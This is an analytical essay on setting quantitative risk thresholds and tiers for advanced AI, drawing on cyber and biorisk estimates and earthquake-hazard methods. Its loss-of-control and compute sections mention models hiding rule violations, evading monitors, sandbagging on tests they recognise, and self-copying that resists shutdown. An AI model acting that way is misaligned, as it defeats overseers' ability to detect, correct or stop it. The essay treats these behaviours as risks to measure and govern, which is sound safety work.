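If the number of attacks without AI is most likely 10 but could be from 1 to 100, the mean is 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10, so the calculated risk more than halves even though the expert has not predicted any improvement. The researchers found that the simulated experts often narrowed ranges like this.

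The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The experts generally disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities.

Murray and colleagues therefore call their results illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can already help people compare risks and choose where to look first. In the small-firm scenario, for instance, attackers without AI found it harder to gain administrator privileges than to spread between machines, while attackers with the AI of late 2025 found spreading harder. The estimated risk also rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench's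 tasks are harder and more realistic. That difference could help a regulator choose which test to use as a trigger, even if every dollar figure in the study were wrong.

### Why expected loss is not enough

SaferAI's method produces a range of estimates for expected yearly loss, which is easy to mistake for an exceedance probability. Suppose every expert agrees that each year there is a 1% chance of an attack costing $200 billion, and no chance of any other attack. The expected loss is then $2 billion a year. The experts could be certain that the expected yearly loss exceeds $1 billion, even though there is a 99% chance of no losses in a given year.

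The two measures are connected through the hazard curve. If λ(x) is the yearly rate of attacks that cost more than x, then:

expected yearly loss = ∫ λ(x) dx

The expected loss is the area under the whole curve, whereas a limit such as "no more than a 1% chance a year of an attack costing over $1 billion" concerns the curve's height at one point. Two curves can therefore have the same area but very different heights at that point. A thousand attacks a year costing $2 million each also give an expected loss of $2 billion, but they wouldn't break the limit because none of them costs over $1 billion.

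An analyst calculating an exceedance probability needs to know how losses vary between successful attacks, and the rare, very large losses matter most. In the cyber study, experts estimated the average damage and their uncertainty about that average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find extreme losses hard to judge intuitively, that modelling those losses separately would probably be more accurate, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

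*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by GovAI, gives estimates of both kinds. Worms are programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroyed or locked data. According to the study, the main obstacle to building a worm is finding "elite exploits", ways into widely used software that need no action from the victim and give the attacker extensive control. When cybersecurity experts and forecasters in a pilot survey considered a world in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

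The tripled chance is the kind of figure a probability-based tier needs because it specifies an event, a size of harm and a period. But the survey was small, its evidence was patchy, and the figure applies only if AI has a specific capability. Someone would still have to establish whether a given model has that capability.

### Correlated inputs

In its calculation, SaferAI treats the four factors as independent for a given level of AI capability, but they probably aren't. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, and if experts have underestimated one skill, they may have underestimated the other.

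In the worked example, suppose each of the four uplift factors is equally likely to be 20% higher or 20% lower than stated. The yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack falls from 2.1% to 0.9% if all four are lower, and rises to 4.4% if all four are higher. If the errors are independent, they usually offset each other partly, and all four factors are high only one time in 16. If the errors have a common cause, such as a general misjudgement of how useful the AI is, all four are high half the time. The common cause also raises the average rate by about a quarter, because the high outcome is further above 0.0216 than the low outcome is below it.

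Ignoring correlation therefore makes the range too narrow and can also make the average too low. If a limit applies to the 95th percentile of the estimates, this could determine whether a model passes.

Including the correlations takes a lot of work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review informed by a workshop with 22 experts, notes that five factors have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten factors have 45. Experts would have to estimate the strength of each correlation, usually with no data. SaferAI has so far left correlations out because it isn't clear that including badly estimated ones would be better than including none.

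The attack steps are less of a problem, because experts estimate the chance of each one assuming the previous one succeeded. But this only helps if they think carefully about what they can infer from that success. Suppose a tenth of firms have very poor security, and an attacker can complete all three steps at those firms and none of them anywhere else. Each step on its own then has a 10% chance of success. Multiplying the three gives a 0.1% chance that the whole attack succeeds, but the true chance is 10%.

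### Missing scenarios

Hazard rates from different sources add up, so leaving out a source makes the estimated total too low. If the attack in the worked example were one of ten equally likely ways to cause a billion-dollar loss, the total rate would be 0.216 a year, and the chance of at least one such attack in a given year would be 19%. An analyst who modelled only one of the ten would report 2.1%.

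Seismologists also have incomplete lists of faults, but the catalogue of past earthquakes includes those on unlisted faults, and USGS uses it to estimate rates away from known faults. AI risk analysts have no comparable record to cover the threats missing from their lists. Murray and colleagues write that a completely new kind of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach from theirs.

Jackson and colleagues concluded in a 2026 review that many current methods may in practice produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous, because if the attacks included in the estimate already exceed the limit, any others only add to the risk, but it can't show that a model is safe. If a law required companies to prove that they were under a limit, they would need an upper bound, which is much harder to justify.

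Even the lower bound is uncertain, because the models also leave out some things that reduce risk. SaferAI's cyber models keep defences fixed while attackers improve, and they assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI. If defenders also use AI, or the safeguards work, the estimate for a listed attack could be too high.

### Whether to break the question up

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* questioned the value of breaking the problem into so many parts. The commenter suggested asking experts who know a model well to estimate the yearly damage directly, since they could then account for things the formula omits, such as more criminals adopting an attack once it proves profitable. The commenter also thought that agreement on narrow questions could be deceptive. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about something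 that the analyst's formula doesn't show.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. They added that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and that a broad question would let each expert imagine a different scenario. They also cited older studies in which breaking a question up improved estimates, but accepted that the findings might not apply to AI. Their stronger argument is that a single overall estimate doesn't show where the risk comes from or which safeguard would reduce it most.

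Both sides have a point, and the two kinds of estimate can check each other. If experts put the total at 10% a year but their estimates for the individual factors multiply to 1%, either the analysis has left something out or the experts have overestimated the total. SaferAI would like to make this comparison but has not had the time or the money.

### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked them to estimate the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, had certain capabilities or if particular safeguards were in place. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models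 and the efficacy of safeguards* describes this as the largest study of expert views on how LLMs might help people use biological weapons.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that LLMs had gained several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

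This is close to the form that Koessler and colleagues proposed for a risk threshold. It specifies the harm (more than 100,000 deaths), the period (a year) and an uplift of 1.2 percentage points. The baseline corresponds to a return period of about 330 years, and the figure with the added capabilities corresponds to about 67 years. Someone could compare those numbers directly with a limit.

The experts' estimates are extremely high by the standards of other industries. If the British regulator's proposed limit for accidents that kill 50 or more is extended along the gentler of the two lines in the last section, it would allow a single industrial activity a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing 100,000 people. The experts' baseline is 30,000 times as high, and the uplift is 120,000 times as high. The danger may really be that great, or the estimates may be too high because people are bad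 at distinguishing between very small probabilities. Someone who considers an epidemic "very unlikely" may write 0.3% without any reason to prefer it to 0.03%. The survey alone can't show which explanation is right. The ratio between an expert's two answers may be more trustworthy than either answer, since some of the error would affect both.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar result by combining separate estimates. It considered AI that enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The study estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a cost of about $100 billion. Dividing those deaths by the rise of 0.85 percentage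 points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and gave similar medians, with wide uncertainty. In both this study and the survey, the estimated risk rises by roughly five to seven times. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two estimates cover different events and assume different AI capabilities, and the respondents may have relied on the same small body of evidence.

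The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters to predict the outcome of a randomised trial, run by an organisation called Active Site, of whether access to LLMs improves people's skills in a biology laboratory. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates were much closer together once they had also seen one another's forecasts.

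Forecasters also expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found that LLMs made people five times as successful. In a formula that simply multiplies factors, a fivefold increase in the chance of success would make an attack five times as likely. The forecasters apparently thought that laboratory skill was only one of the obstacles, or that a trial would exaggerate what people can do on their own. Either way, a company can't treat its test results as a direct measure of risk.

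All these figures are conditional on what AI can do. To combine them into one probability, an analyst has to weight each figure by how likely its condition is, as in a logic tree. If there were a 40% chance that LLMs would have the capabilities in the institute's survey, and the risk without those capabilities were 0.3% a year, the overall risk would be 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 0.3%, or about 0.8% a year.

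### Order-of-magnitude bands

Where evidence is too thin for a specific number, an analyst can give a range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a system like this in 2025. Murray and colleagues, in their paper on SaferAI's method, describe it as a table with ten levels of risk that combines the severity of a harm, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with bands of likelihood. The bands are wide enough to span orders of magnitude. To choose one, the assessor multiplies three probabilities:

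P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor estimates these probabilities at 40%, 5% and 1%, their product is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. That falls in the band between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and doubling any one of the estimates would leave it there. Experts can therefore disagree considerably about the estimates and still agree on the band. The band also has numerical limits, which words like "unlikely" or "significant" lack, so an outsider can argue that it is wrong.

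Wisakanto's group also looks for scenarios more systematically than SaferAI does. Assessors work through a list of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect, and trace how each could lead to harm. This makes them less likely to miss an important scenario, although SaferAI's researchers worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios.

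But wide bands can hide large changes. Suppose one band runs from 0.1% to 1% a year and the next from 1% to 10%. The biological forecast's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would move it from the lower band to the higher one. Another fivefold rise, to 7.5%, would add six percentage points but leave it in the same band. Bands therefore suit absolute limits better than limits on uplift, especially if regulators put the absolute limit at the edge of a band.

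### A network that updates

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to judge how close AI is to a risk threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, joined by arrows that show which quantities influence which. Each quantity has a probability for every state it could be in, given the states of the quantities that influence it. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but each follows one type of attack from start to finish. Jackson and colleagues want to represent the wider situation, including defences, and calculate the probability that risk has reached a level such as "high" or "intolerable".

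A network with two nodes shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model can write scam emails as well as an expert. The chance that losses from such emails will double within a year is 60% if it can and 10% if it can't. The overall chance of doubling is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%.

Testers then give the model an exam that a capable model would pass 90% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time. It passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is capable rises to:

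(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

As the chance that the model is capable rises, the chance that losses will double also rises, from 25% to 43%. The network also works in reverse, from losses to capability. If losses had doubled before anyone ran the exam, the chance that the model was capable would have risen from 30% to 72%. An analyst can therefore use test results, crime figures and expert opinion in the same calculation.

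Jackson and colleagues use phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, to show where the numbers might come from. In one experiment they cite, people clicked the links in 54% of messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for messages from human experts. The rate for ordinary phishing was 12%. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 275,000 in the same quarter of 2020. The click rates could inform a node for how convincing messages are, and the counts could inform a node for the number of attacks. But the counts don't show how much of the increase AI caused, and phishing was also growing for other reasons.

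The probabilities soon become hard to supply, because a node influenced by five others, each with three possible states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 243 combinations (3^5). A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues add that security companies, whose reports would supply much of the data, have a commercial reason to exaggerate threats. The calculation also doesn't settle what should count as "intolerable", which they regard as a question for society.

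Of these methods, a network is best for keeping an estimate current, bands are best for expressing a rough estimate without overstating its precision, and SaferAI's detailed scenarios are best for showing what to fix. Regulators can use more than one. Participants in the workshop that informed the 2026 review favoured running several models side by side, as climate scientists do, and using the differences between their results to learn which assumptions matter.

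### Loss of control

The estimates so far concern people who misuse AI. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it, so the numbers of attackers and attempts have no obvious meaning. There are no past catastrophes to learn from, and Jackson and colleagues note in their 2026 review that nobody has compiled an equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK for the steps that would lead to one. SaferAI has said it is pursuing a different, more qualitative approach for these risks.

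The absence of disasters so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If disasters follow a Poisson distribution, four years without one rules out only rates above about 0.75 a year at 95% confidence, because exp(−0.75 × 4) is about 5%. Fifty years without one would lower the bound to 0.06 a year, still far above any limit a government is likely to set. The bound also assumes that future AI systems are as safe as past ones.

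Researchers can estimate some components of the probability of harm. They can give a model thousands of tasks and count how often it breaks a rule, tries to get round a restriction or hides what it has done. They can also plant bad behaviour and count how often a monitoring system catches it. If a model breaks a serious rule once in 10,000 tasks and carries out a million tasks a day, and the monitor misses 1% of violations, about one violation a day will go undetected. A company could set a limit on that number and check whether the model stays within it.

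But the estimate does not give the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody has data on how often an unnoticed violation would lead to a disaster, or on whether people could regain control afterwards. The estimate itself may not hold outside the laboratory, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Participants in the 2026 workshop raised this problem about AI testing in general.

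More testing of this kind would not remove another difficulty. Criminal groups act more or less separately, but copies of one AI model share the same training and possibly the same hidden flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause disasters at a rate of 0.5 a year, and a 95% chance that it is harmless. The average rate is then 0.025 a year, which under the Poisson law would give a 22% chance of at least one disaster in ten years. The true chance is just under 5%, because a harmless model stays harmless however long it runs.

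Almost all the uncertainty in this example is about which kind of model the company has built, rather than chance. A single yearly rate would hide that. An assessor could instead report the 5% and the 0.5 separately, as two branches of a logic tree, and give the evidence for each. For loss of control, both numbers would currently be judgements, with no agreed method for deriving them.

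## Turning the estimates into tiers and triggers

A usable limit on yearly risk needs a trigger that somebody can check before the developer decides whether to train a model, how to guard it and whether to release it. Nobody can check the limit itself by waiting to see what happens, because a model that causes billion-dollar attacks at a rate of 0.01 a year has a 90% chance of causing none in its first ten years. Builders have a trigger of this kind in the Seismic Design Category, which they can look up without calculating how often the ground will shake. For AI, the obvious candidates are a test score and the amount of computing used in training.

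### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues would use a risk limit mainly to help set capability thresholds. They want a company to consider expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, such as having a second safeguard in case the first fails, alongside its risk estimate. The company might even keep a threshold that the estimate suggests is too lax, either because the capability brings large benefits or because the estimate looks unreliable. That freedom is reasonable while estimates are this poor, but a company could also use it to ignore an estimate it finds inconvenient. Outsiders could tell which it was doing only if the company published its reasons.

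The risk limit also serves as a backstop if a capability threshold is set at the wrong level. A company that exceeds the limit could be required to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might have the power to veto the release, or to run more thorough tests with outside evaluators. Exceeding the limit need not block the release automatically.

Many industries set two limits on risk. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Two such limits for AI would produce three tiers and two capability thresholds.

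### A worked trigger

In the invented estimate from the last section, attacks costing over $1 billion happen 0.004 times a year without AI and 0.0216 times with it. Suppose the higher figure applies when attackers have a model that completes every task on a hacking benchmark, and the lower one when their model completes none. Suppose also that the logarithm of the rate rises in a straight line with the score, so that every ten extra points multiply the rate by about 1.18. With s as the score, from 0 to 1, the yearly rate is:

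λ(s) = 0.004 × 5.4^s

A limit of 1% a year corresponds to a rate of 0.01005 under the Poisson law. The trigger is the score at which the rate reaches that figure:

s = ln(0.01005 / 0.004) / ln(5.4) ≈ 0.55

On a benchmark with 40 tasks, a model would enter the stricter tier by completing 22 of them. A tester can count completed tasks without knowing anything about criminal groups. With a second limit of 0.5% a year, a milder tier would start at a score of about 13%.

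However, the trigger is only as accurate as the estimate behind it. The table shows the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack if the estimate is right, and if it is too high or too low by a factor of three.

| Benchmark score | Estimate is right | Estimate is three times too low | Estimate is three times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
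| 75% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 0.7% |

If the estimate is three times too low, the risk exceeds the 1% limit even at a score of zero, before AI has contributed anything. No trigger is needed if the estimate is three times too high, because even a model with a perfect score stays under the limit. Errors this large are plausible, since SaferAI's human and simulated experts could differ more than tenfold on the total increase in risk.

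An error by a factor of k moves the trigger by ln(k) / ln(5.4) of the whole scale, where 5.4 is the factor by which a perfect-scoring model multiplies the rate. An error by a factor of three therefore moves the trigger by 65 percentage points. If a perfect-scoring model multiplied the rate by 100 instead, the same error would move the trigger by only 24 points. Errors thus move calculated triggers least for the harms whose rates AI multiplies most.

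Earthquake engineers' estimated rates have errors at least as large, but these correspond to much smaller errors in the strength of the shaking. Required strength also rises smoothly with the mapped shaking, so an underestimate usually makes a building somewhat too weak. An AI tier switches a whole set of safeguards on or off, so an underestimate could leave all of them off.

The trigger also depends on the shape of the curve. If the rate itself, rather than its logarithm, rose in a straight line with the score, the trigger would fall at 34%. Analysts can roughly estimate the shape by asking experts about several levels of capability, as SaferAI did, but they have no record of attacks at each level to check the answers against.

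Limiting the added risk instead of the total helps when the estimate is too low. Suppose a rule lets a model add 0.6 percentage points to the yearly risk, which again puts the trigger at 55% if the estimate is right. If the estimate is three times too low, the trigger moves to 24% and still separates weaker models from stronger ones. If it is three times too high, even a perfect score adds slightly less than 0.6 points, so no model reaches the limit. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer limits on added risk for dangers that existed before AI, but they would state the increase in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

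The size of a limit also has to depend on how many scenarios it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers during a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, about the same total. If a 1% limit covered ten types of cyberattack and a regulator divided it equally, each type would get 0.1%. Even without AI, the risk of the attack in the example exceeds that, so no test score could serve as its trigger.

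### When the numbers are too uncertain

One way to handle uncertain estimates is to set the trigger below its calculated value. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends safety buffers so that a borderline system doesn't end up in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger where measurement is worse and where the tier is more dangerous. In the example, allowing for an estimate that is too low by a factor of two would move the trigger from 55% to about 14%. Allowing for a factor of three would put every model in the strict tier, so the score would no longer separate models into tiers.

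The memo recommends basing tiers on numerical probabilities wherever analysts can produce usable ones. Its example treats a 1% chance of serious harm as acceptable and a 5% chance as unacceptable. Cyberattacks are its main candidate, because there are records of attacks from before AI and a system for reporting them already exists. The memo also predicts that AI will exploit easy flaws in weak systems before hard ones in well-protected systems. If so, analysts could use small losses to correct their estimates before large losses occur. This is plausible for criminals who improve gradually, but less so if a company releases a model that is suddenly much better at hacking.

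Where the numbers would be too uncertain, the memo recommends basing tiers on scenarios. The full scenario defines the top tier, and partial versions define lower ones. For loss of control, the top tier might cover a model that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running despite its developer's efforts to stop it. A lower tier might cover a model that can copy itself in a test but can't keep running when its developer tries to stop it. Testers could check for either, but nobody could tell whether the top tier for loss of control was as dangerous as the top tier for cyberattacks.

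Caputo and colleagues reserve tiers based on capabilities alone for cases where scenarios also fail. Most companies now do the reverse and start with capabilities. Capability tests are simple to run, but they can miss dangers from a model with very uneven abilities, and they don't measure how much harm would follow if safeguards failed. They also give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a more skilful user may get more out of it than the testers did.

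### Sorting a system more than once

An engineer normally assigns a building's category at the design stage. *Risk Tiers* recommends sorting an AI system repeatedly, because some safeguards have to be in place before anyone can test the finished model:

| Stage | Evidence | What the tier decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecast from the planned computing, data and design | Protection against theft during training; which later safeguards to prepare |
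| During training | Tests of partly trained versions | Whether the forecast was too low and more precautions are necessary |
| After the main training run | Tests of the base model, plus expected gains from later training and tools | Safeguards to add before release |
| After further training | New tests with the safeguards in place | Whether to consider release or add more safeguards |
| After release | New tools, new attackers or new ways round the safeguards | Whether the model needs further protection |

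The last stage could involve a huge number of old models. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models trained with similar amounts of compute and data, then testing one from each group with the latest tools. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether similar models gain equally from these tools.

Each tier also has to specify what the developer must do. The memo describes two approaches: a company can choose any combination of safeguards that lowers the estimated risk enough, or the regulator can prescribe them. The first approach encourages cheaper safeguards but requires an estimate of how much each one helps, which adds uncertainty to the calculation. The second resembles the earthquake code and suits protection against theft, which a regulator might require whatever the estimated risk. Neither approach works if attackers can remove the safeguards. The memo concludes that extremely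 capable AI systems may then belong in the unacceptable tier whatever their developers do.

### Training compute as a trigger

Compute is a useful measure before training, when there is no model to test. Later, a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, but that wouldn't change how much compute was used to train it. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an initial filter, to pick out models for further scrutiny and early precautions such as better security. They oppose using it to decide whether a model is safe to release.

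A filter can catch some harmless models and still be useful, because the result is mostly extra testing. It is much less useful if dangerous models fall below its threshold. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024, they could attribute recent gains in capability largely to larger training runs. The link between training compute and danger has since weakened in several ways.

Algorithms keep improving, so reaching a given capability takes less and less compute. At the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, well below California's threshold. After just over two years, it would need less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. The capability would be as dangerous as before, but a model trained with that amount of compute would no longer meet either threshold.

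Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can have the same effect much sooner. The smaller model's own training may use a tiny fraction of the computing that the larger model's did, because most of the learning was done in training the larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models trained on answers from its much larger R1. A law that counted only the computing used in that last step would treat the small models as unrelated to R1.

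Extra computing at the time of use is even harder to capture in a training threshold. Suppose a model finds a way into a network on 5% of its attempts. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Repeated attempts work well for hacking because the attacker can usually tell which one succeeded. The amount of training compute is the same whether the attacker makes one attempt or 50. Caputo and colleagues warned in 2025 that this kind of scaling, along with "scaffolding" (software that gives a model tools and organises its work), makes it harder to predict a model's eventual capabilities from its training inputs. A model that seems harmless at release could therefore become dangerous later.

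All three changes increase what people can do with a given amount of training compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. The threshold is still a sensible way to select the largest new models for testing, but it is a poor reason to exempt smaller ones. A regulator could also include smaller models in the tier if they score highly on a test or if a developer distilled them from a model already covered.

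Test scores also depend on how much computing the testers use. A model might complete 40% of the benchmark's tasks with one attempt at each and 70% with 50 attempts, so it would be below the 55% trigger in the first test and above it in the second. A rule based on a score therefore has to specify the amount of computing and the tools used in the test. Otherwise a developer could stay in the lower tier by testing the model with little computing.

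### The case for leaving probabilities out

The worked example also gives a reason to use capability thresholds without probabilities. An error well within the range of expert disagreement would move the 55% off the scale, so the figure is less exact than it looks. A company whose model scored 60% would also have a strong incentive to commission a lower risk estimate. Nobody could verify that the risk is 1.1% a year, whereas a tester can check that the model completed 24 of 40 tasks.

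Companies also have experience with capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among the features shared by 12 companies' policies. Laboratories have used biosafety levels for decades, and these match precautions to the organism and the work without specifying a yearly probability of an outbreak. A regulator that waits for reliable probabilities may have no rule in place when a dangerous model arrives.

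These reasons support using the test score as the trigger, but only weakly support omitting the estimate behind it. Omitting the estimate makes errors in the threshold harder to find without making the threshold more accurate. Koessler and colleagues add that a company that sets thresholds separately for different dangers can accidentally accept very different levels of risk, and so spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a greater one. A company can also set thresholds too strictly if it considers only whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely it is to do so.

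Outsiders have little to test when a tier is defined only in words. For example, a sample framework from METR defines an unacceptable tier as a level of risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

Companies can also relax such thresholds quietly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that commitments had sometimes weakened without clear justification. If a company raised its trigger from 55% to 80%, it could describe the change as a technical refinement. But if the curve from the worked example were on record, readers could calculate that the accepted risk had risen from 1% to 1.5% a year. Both absolute figures might be wrong, but the company would still have to explain the increase.

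Companies could therefore publish the estimate, its range and the trigger together. If the range extends beyond both ends of the test's scale, as it does in the worked example, they should admit that they set the trigger by judgement and explain how.

### Fixed prohibitions

Some rules don't need a probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. It observes that each field combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of the wider range of risks, and argues that AI should have both. The American earthquake code also prohibits placing a category E building where an active fault could rupture the ground, however strong its design.

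An AI law could similarly forbid developers to publish a model that had passed a specified test of its ability to help with biological weapons. The rule would not depend on an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and an inspector could check whether the company had complied. It would burden researchers who wanted the model for harmless work, so legislators would need to keep the list of prohibitions short.

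A prohibition on the model's own behaviour is much harder to guarantee. Developers train current models instead of programming their behaviour by hand, so nobody can inspect the code and confirm that a model will never help make a pathogen. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for new kinds of AI system that are provably safe. For today's models, promising that something will "never" happen amounts to claiming that its probability is very low, and someone still has to test that claim.

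### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US government agencies set the tiers instead of companies. The standards agency NIST would work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to define a common scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, along with a plan to implement it.

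The proposal is based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels. It includes no probabilities, so "hazard" there means how dangerous a model is, not what it means in earthquake engineering. A common scale would still improve on the present system in one respect, because two companies could no longer put equally capable models in different tiers.

The nuclear comparison is weaker for measurement. A facility's operator can weigh its radioactive material, and better software won't make the same quantity more dangerous, as it can with an AI model. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) objects more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

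Six months also looks too short for parts of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem with OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, saying that it relied on evaluation methods and measures of loss of control that did not yet exist. The Institute expected these to take several years to build, and the hazard scale would need much of the same work. Agencies might manage a first version for cyberattacks in six months, since they have tests and incidents to draw on, but they would have to base a level for loss of control on scenarios. They can't calibrate the top of the scale against real incidents either, because there has been no AI catastrophe.

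The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes a less centralised system, in which companies would keep their own safety frameworks but meet minimum federal standards. ARI also complains that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. A published scale would at least let a developer know before release which level applied to its model. The agencies would also have to publish the harm they had in mind at each level, and their range of estimates of its likelihood, so that the public could judge whether the levels were set correctly.

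## Keeping the estimates valid while AI changes

Any trigger calculated today depends on today's attackers, models and defences. Earthquake engineers can use one hazard curve for decades because their calculation assumes stationarity, meaning that the yearly rate of earthquakes from each source stays the same. For AI, a rate that is correct now may be badly wrong within months.

### When the rate changes

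If the rate is constant, the expected number of events is the rate multiplied by the number of years. If the rate changes, the expected number is the area under a graph of the rate over time. The chance of at least one event then becomes:

P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt)

Here λ(t) is the yearly rate at time t, and T is the length of the period in years. The events must still be independent of each other.

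Suppose a type of AI-enabled attack has a rate of 0.2% a year. If that rate is constant, the expected number over five years is 0.01, and the chance of at least one attack is about 1%. If the rate doubles every year, λ(t) is 0.002 × 2^t, and the expected number is:

0.002 × (2⁵ − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 0.089

The chance of at least one attack is then about 8.6%. More than half of the expected number comes from the fifth year.

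An attack with this starting rate has a return period of 500 years. The chance of at least one attack would reach 50% after about 350 years if the rate stayed constant, but after eight years if the rate doubled every year.

| Yearly change in the rate | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 1.0% |
| Grows by half | 0.25% | 3.2% |
| Doubles | 0.29% | 8.6% |
| Triples | 0.36% | 36% |

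The growth rate makes little difference to a one-year forecast. Over five years, expecting the rate to double each year when it triples causes as large an error as underestimating the starting rate by a factor of five. Forecasters who can't predict growth therefore have good reason to keep their forecasts short.

### One-year earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have already had to forecast a hazard that people were changing. Oil and gas companies in the central United States inject wastewater into deep wells, and the pressure can weaken faults and set off earthquakes. The region averaged 24 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more from 1973 to 2008, but had 1,010 in 2015.

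USGS left these induced earthquakes out of its 50-year map and began publishing separate one-year forecasts. USGS (2016) explained that it chose a single year because business and policy decisions could quickly change the number of earthquakes. Petersen, Moschetti and colleagues (2017) add in *2017 One‐Year Seismic‐Hazard Forecast for the Central and Eastern United States* that the rates typically change within one to a few years. Officials take longer than that to approve a building code, and buildings last much longer.

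The one-year forecasts still assume that earthquake rates hold steady, but only for a year. According to USGS's *2018 One-Year Model*, the 2016 forecast assumed that recent rates would remain "relatively stationary". The forecast went back to the long-term estimate where induced earthquakes had stopped. It gave north-central Oklahoma and southern Kansas, where they were most frequent, a 5% to 12% chance of shaking strong enough to crack plaster and weak masonry, similar to the chance from natural earthquakes in parts of California.

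The 2016 forecast did well in Oklahoma. All 21 of the state's earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more happened inside the area with the highest forecast hazard. Petersen and colleagues calculated that these earthquakes would have shaken about 9% of that area hard enough to cause damage, which is within the forecast range of 5% to 12%. They describe this as an informal check. The forecast did less well in north Texas and north Arkansas, where the forecast hazard was high but nobody recorded an earthquake of magnitude 2.7 or more.

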